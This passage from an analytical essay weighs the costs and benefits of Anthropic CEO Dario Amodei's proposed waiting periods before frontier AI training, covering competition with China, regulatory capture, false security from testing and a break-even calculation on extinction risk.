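A developer that slows down may let another take the lead. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei's view that this delay is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

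A law that binds every American frontier company solves the domestic part of the problem, but it doesn't bind Chinese companies. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 90-day wait set American companies back a full 90 days, two waits would use up a six-month lead.

The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers keep working with the older models during the wait. If the new model would double their speed, a 90-day wait would set them back only 45 days, since in that time they would still do work that would have taken 45 days with the new model.

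Delaying an AI launch could let a less careful developer launch first. The added risk depends on how much the delay raises the chance of that happening and how much more dangerous that developer's launch would be. If the delay raised the chance by 5 percentage points, and the launch was 2 percentage points more likely to end in extinction, the added risk would be 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. The delay would reduce the overall risk only if it cut the danger at home by more than that. Nobody has measured either number. Amodei proposes export controls and cooperation with China on safety to keep the first number low.

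Other critics think Amodei is asking for far too little. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In September, Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought the driver ought to stop, while Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

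Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each generation would take 12 weeks in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days for each would take 12 to 18 months. The longer waits would give safety researchers much more time but could use up most of the lead over China. Amodei can't fully answer both sets of critics unless China slows down too.

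### Power in too few hands

An agency that can stop a training run could use that power to reward its friends or punish a company that criticizes the government. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes the combination of blocking powers and capability limits as "something close to a license to train", since the agency could act even without imminent danger. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive" decisions. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, though neither would stop a government determined to abuse the power.

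The opposite worry is that the rules would serve a few large companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape regulation for their own benefit. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would pay 0.2% of its revenue, while a startup with $40 million would pay 50%.

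Amodei's outline doesn't cover startups, so that objection doesn't apply to it. It could become a good objection later, depending on how the law defines the frontier. In October, Sacks criticized an earlier bill, drafted by Anthropic, that set the threshold at models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thinks this threshold would eventually catch small companies. If the computing power that a startup can afford doubles every year, a startup at a tenth of the threshold today will cross it in a little over three years. Exempting small models has a drawback too, because safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and strip of their protections.

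Amodei's motives also attract suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A leading company may well like rules that preserve its lead, but this particular wait holds the leader back most, since it has the best model to use in building the next one. In any case, a suspect motive is a reason to have somebody else write the details, which is roughly what Karpf wants.

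*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. Liability leaves small companies alone until they hurt someone, and it gives no official the power to stop a training run. It works well for harms a company can pay for, but badly for a disaster that costs more than the company owns, and not at all for one that leaves nobody to sue. Amodei would keep liability and add the rules to it.

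### A jump when the pause ends

A ban on training large models doesn't stop engineers from building faster chips or finding better methods. When the ban ends, developers can use all of that progress at once. If the computing power available for training doubles every year, the first model trained after a three-year ban could use eight times as much as the last one before it. Without the ban, testers would first have seen models trained with two and four times the original computing power, and could have learned from their faults.

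The danger is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly reasoning of this kind, and it applies much more to long pauses than to short ones. At the same rate of growth, computing power would rise by only about 19% during a 90-day wait. A government that imposed a long pause could also require developers to resume in steps.

Pausing too early could be one of the badly designed pauses Bostrom warns about if, as he assumes, safety researchers learn fastest from a finished system. Suppose launch risk is 20%, and a year of research removes one-twentieth of that risk if done before the system exists, but two-fifths if done afterward. A one-year pause would lower the risk to 19% if it came early and to 12% if it came late. The same number of people would die of other causes during either pause. A society that used up its patience and its lead on the early pause might be unable to pause again later.

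Amodei's waiting period does fairly well by this standard because it begins after a model exists. In Anthropic's 14-day version, safety and security teams can use the new model for the whole period.

### False security

Testing can make people trust AI models too much. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous and testers catch 6 of them. If people rely on the models as much as before, testing cuts the harm by 60%. But the 4 dangerous models that testers missed are now certified. If people rely on certified models two and a half times as heavily as they relied on untested ones, the harm is the same as it was without testing.

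Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, take this thought much further. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her may turn a broken ankle into a death. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

1. AI safety will fail at some point. (They suggest counting any failure that directly kills 10,000 people or more.)
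2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.
5. So people should not provide AI safety measures.

The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and ask which premise the reader would give up. They don't object to sterilizing surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel doesn't become more dangerous over time.

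Safety measures that make AI disasters rarer can still increase expected harm, because they also delay disasters until AI is more powerful. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a late one would kill 100 million. Preventing the early failure reduces expected deaths only if the chance of the late one is below 1 in 10,000. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone can make AI that reliable, because fallible people have to write the rules and the safety code, and each step closer to perfection is harder than the last. AI might help with safety too, but even a brief period in which the danger outgrew the protection would be enough for a disaster.

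The argument is weaker on what happens after the first failure. A climber who breaks an ankle goes home, but an AI industry that had killed 10,000 people might not stop for good. It might also fix the fault and reach the same level of capability a few years later. In that case, withholding the safety measures would lead to 10,000 deaths without preventing anything. Cappelen and colleagues discuss replies of this type, along with measures that reduce the harm from a failure, as a net would for a falling climber.

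The kind of safety measure also matters. Chalk helps a climber go higher, whereas a power to block training is like a rule that keeps her near the ground. The argument therefore counts in favor of some of Amodei's rules. It counts against his capability limits only if developers who have met the safety conditions then build something more powerful than they would otherwise have dared to.

### Costs that lower incomes

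Another argument is that expensive rules cause deaths by making people poorer. Poorer people tend to live in worse housing, own fewer smoke detectors and suffer more stress, and on average they die younger. Sunstein describes how this idea reached the US government. The workplace safety agency had estimated that a rule on air contaminants would save eight to thirteen lives a year. James McRae, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, wrote that the rule's cost might lead to additional deaths and asked the agency to investigate. The agency replied that the evidence was speculative. After a public outcry, in which Senator John Glenn called the claim "Alice-in-Wonderland", the White House office backed down.

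Sunstein thinks governments should take seriously the harm that a rule's costs can do to health by making people poorer, and several studies support this effect. Its size is uncertain, partly because illness also makes people poor. It also depends on who pays. One study he cites found that a rule's costs do about half as much damage to health when the richest people pay them as when the poorest do.

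Deaths from lost income belong in a separate category from the five risks above, because any expense of the same size would cause them. If every $20 million of lost income leads to one death, and Amodei's rules cost $1 billion a year, the rules would cause 50 deaths a year, or perhaps fewer if wealthy investors paid most of the cost. An analyst who includes those deaths should not also subtract the $1 billion, since that would count the same loss twice.

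### The break-even

These effects can go into one calculation. Let a be the amount by which a delay cuts the probability of extinction, and r the amount by which it raises that probability in other ways, for instance by helping a careless rival. Let D be the number of lives the delay costs, and B the number it saves through ancillary benefits. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay saves lives in expectation if:

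8.2 billion × (a − r) + B > D

Start with a delay that costs 100,000 lives and has no side effects on r or B. It pays if a is greater than 100,000 ÷ 8.2 billion, or 1 in 82,000. The table varies both numbers and gives the net gain or loss in expected lives:

| Lives lost to the delay | Break-even cut in extinction risk | Cut of 1 in 1,000,000 | Cut of 1 in 10,000 | Cut of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
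| 10,000 | 1 in 820,000 | −1,800 | +810,000 | +8.2 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 82,000 | −92,000 | +720,000 | +8.1 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,200 | −990,000 | −180,000 | +7.2 million |
| 15.3 million | 1 in 540 | −15.3 million | −14.5 million | −7.1 million |

The bottom row is the worst case for a 90-day delay. It uses Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day and assumes that superintelligence would have prevented all of them. Even then, if the risk is 10%, as Evan Hubinger estimates, the delay needs to remove only about 2% of that risk to prevent as many expected deaths as it causes. If safety research removes 10% of the risk each year, 90 days would remove about 2.6%, which is just enough. If research removes only 5% a year, the delay would cause more expected deaths than it prevents.

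Someone who estimates the total risk of extinction from AI at 1 in a million should oppose every delay in the table, because even eliminating that risk would save only 8,200 expected lives. The two sides could therefore agree on how much harm each delay would cause and still disagree about whether to delay.

The other benefits of a delay reduce how much it must lower extinction risk to be worthwhile. Outside testers checking models for loss of control would also check whether the models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. While slowing down, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Constantin, which should make its models harder to steal. If such work saved 30,000 lives, a delay that caused 100,000 deaths would need to cut extinction risk by only 1 in 117,000 to be worthwhile. If it saved more than 100,000 lives, the delay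 would be worthwhile even to someone who thinks AI cannot cause extinction.

Waiting can do far more harm by helping a careless rival than by delaying cures. In the example above, helping a rival added 1 in 1,000 to the risk, or 8.2 million expected deaths, which is 82 times the number expected from late treatments. Opponents of a short wait therefore have a stronger case if they argue from competition with China rather than from medicine, provided they can defend the numbers.

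The formula counts every death equally, but Sunstein suggests counting quality-adjusted years of life instead. Suppose the people who die waiting for treatments would each have gained 10 good years, while extinction would take 40 from the average person. The break-even probability then falls to a quarter of its former level, or 1 in 328,000. This adjustment makes no difference if AI would give everyone centuries of extra life, because extinction would take those centuries from everyone too.

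### Designs that reduce both dangers

The 1992 drug law was close to a risk-superior move. Patients got new medicines sooner because the FDA had more reviewers, and the law did not formally lower the standard of proof. An AI law could copy it by charging frontier companies for their own evaluations, so that testers finish within the waiting period instead of extending it. A fee that rose with revenue would also address much of Sacks's complaint about fixed costs.

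In September, Amodei considered capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers limits on capabilities that rise as a model becomes safer, because a company can meet them by improving safety, whereas a computing cap would only slow the company down.

Wiener also recommends adaptive licensing, in which regulators approve a product for a small group and extend the approval as evidence comes in. A new model might go first to hospitals and security researchers, who stand to benefit considerably from early access and can report faults. Regulators would have to revise such a scheme often. Wiener mentions American safety standards that are reviewed every five or ten years, by which time the models an AI rule was written for would be obsolete. But frequent changes also make it hard for companies to plan.

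### Catastrophe–catastrophe trade-offs

Wiener uses the term "catastrophe–catastrophe trade-off" for a choice in which a precaution against one catastrophe could cause another. Advice to be careful doesn't help, because either choice could lead to disaster.

The global ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, which would cover advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it, could lead to war if a nuclear power refused to comply. Suppose the ban would lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 4%, but enforcing it would add a 2% chance of a war that kills 2 billion people. The ban would prevent 0.06 × 8.2 billion = 492 million expected deaths and cause 40 million, so it is clearly worth it on these numbers. If both extinction risks were a tenth as large and the added chance of war were 5%, the ban would prevent 49 million expected deaths and cause 100 million, so it would not be worth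 it.

The survivors of a war could rebuild, so anyone who cares about future generations would accept a somewhat higher risk of war to prevent extinction. They would still want to know how large that risk was.

Amodei's plan is much milder and doesn't involve enforcement against other countries. It could still cause a different catastrophe if it made the United States lose its lead and an authoritarian government used superintelligence to rule permanently. That outcome might kill few people, so counting deaths would leave out most of what is wrong with it.

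### Who should have to prove what

People often try to win this dispute by assigning the burden of proof, which decides it before anyone has looked at the evidence. Requiring developers to prove that a system is safe would stop any from being built, because no test can rule out every failure, while requiring regulators to prove that a system is dangerous could mean waiting for a disaster.

Sunstein wants American agencies to consider side effects and keep total risk as low as they can, and he wants courts to strike down decisions that raise it. But he doesn't ask agencies to investigate everything before acting. When the Environmental Protection Agency moved to ban asbestos, it could test the existing substitutes for asbestos brake linings, which might have been worse, but not substitutes that nobody had invented yet. Sunstein thinks it may have been reasonable to act on asbestos and evaluate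 new substitutes later.

The same division applies to AI. Regulators can find out what an audit costs a startup, and they should do so before they write the law. They can't yet know how a Chinese company will behave in 2028, so they shouldn't have to prove that it won't take the lead, and their opponents shouldn't be able to assume that it will.

The burden of proof should also be heavier for whoever proposes the step that is harder to undo. Congress can repeal a 90-day wait, but a superintelligence may be impossible to recall, and nobody can undo a nuclear war. A company that wants to launch a superintelligence therefore bears a heavy burden, as does anyone who would enforce a ban by force, while Amodei bears a much lighter one. Developers should also carry more of the burden because they hold most of the evidence about what their models can do. A company that refuses to let outsiders test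 a model cannot reasonably fault them for failing to show that it is dangerous.
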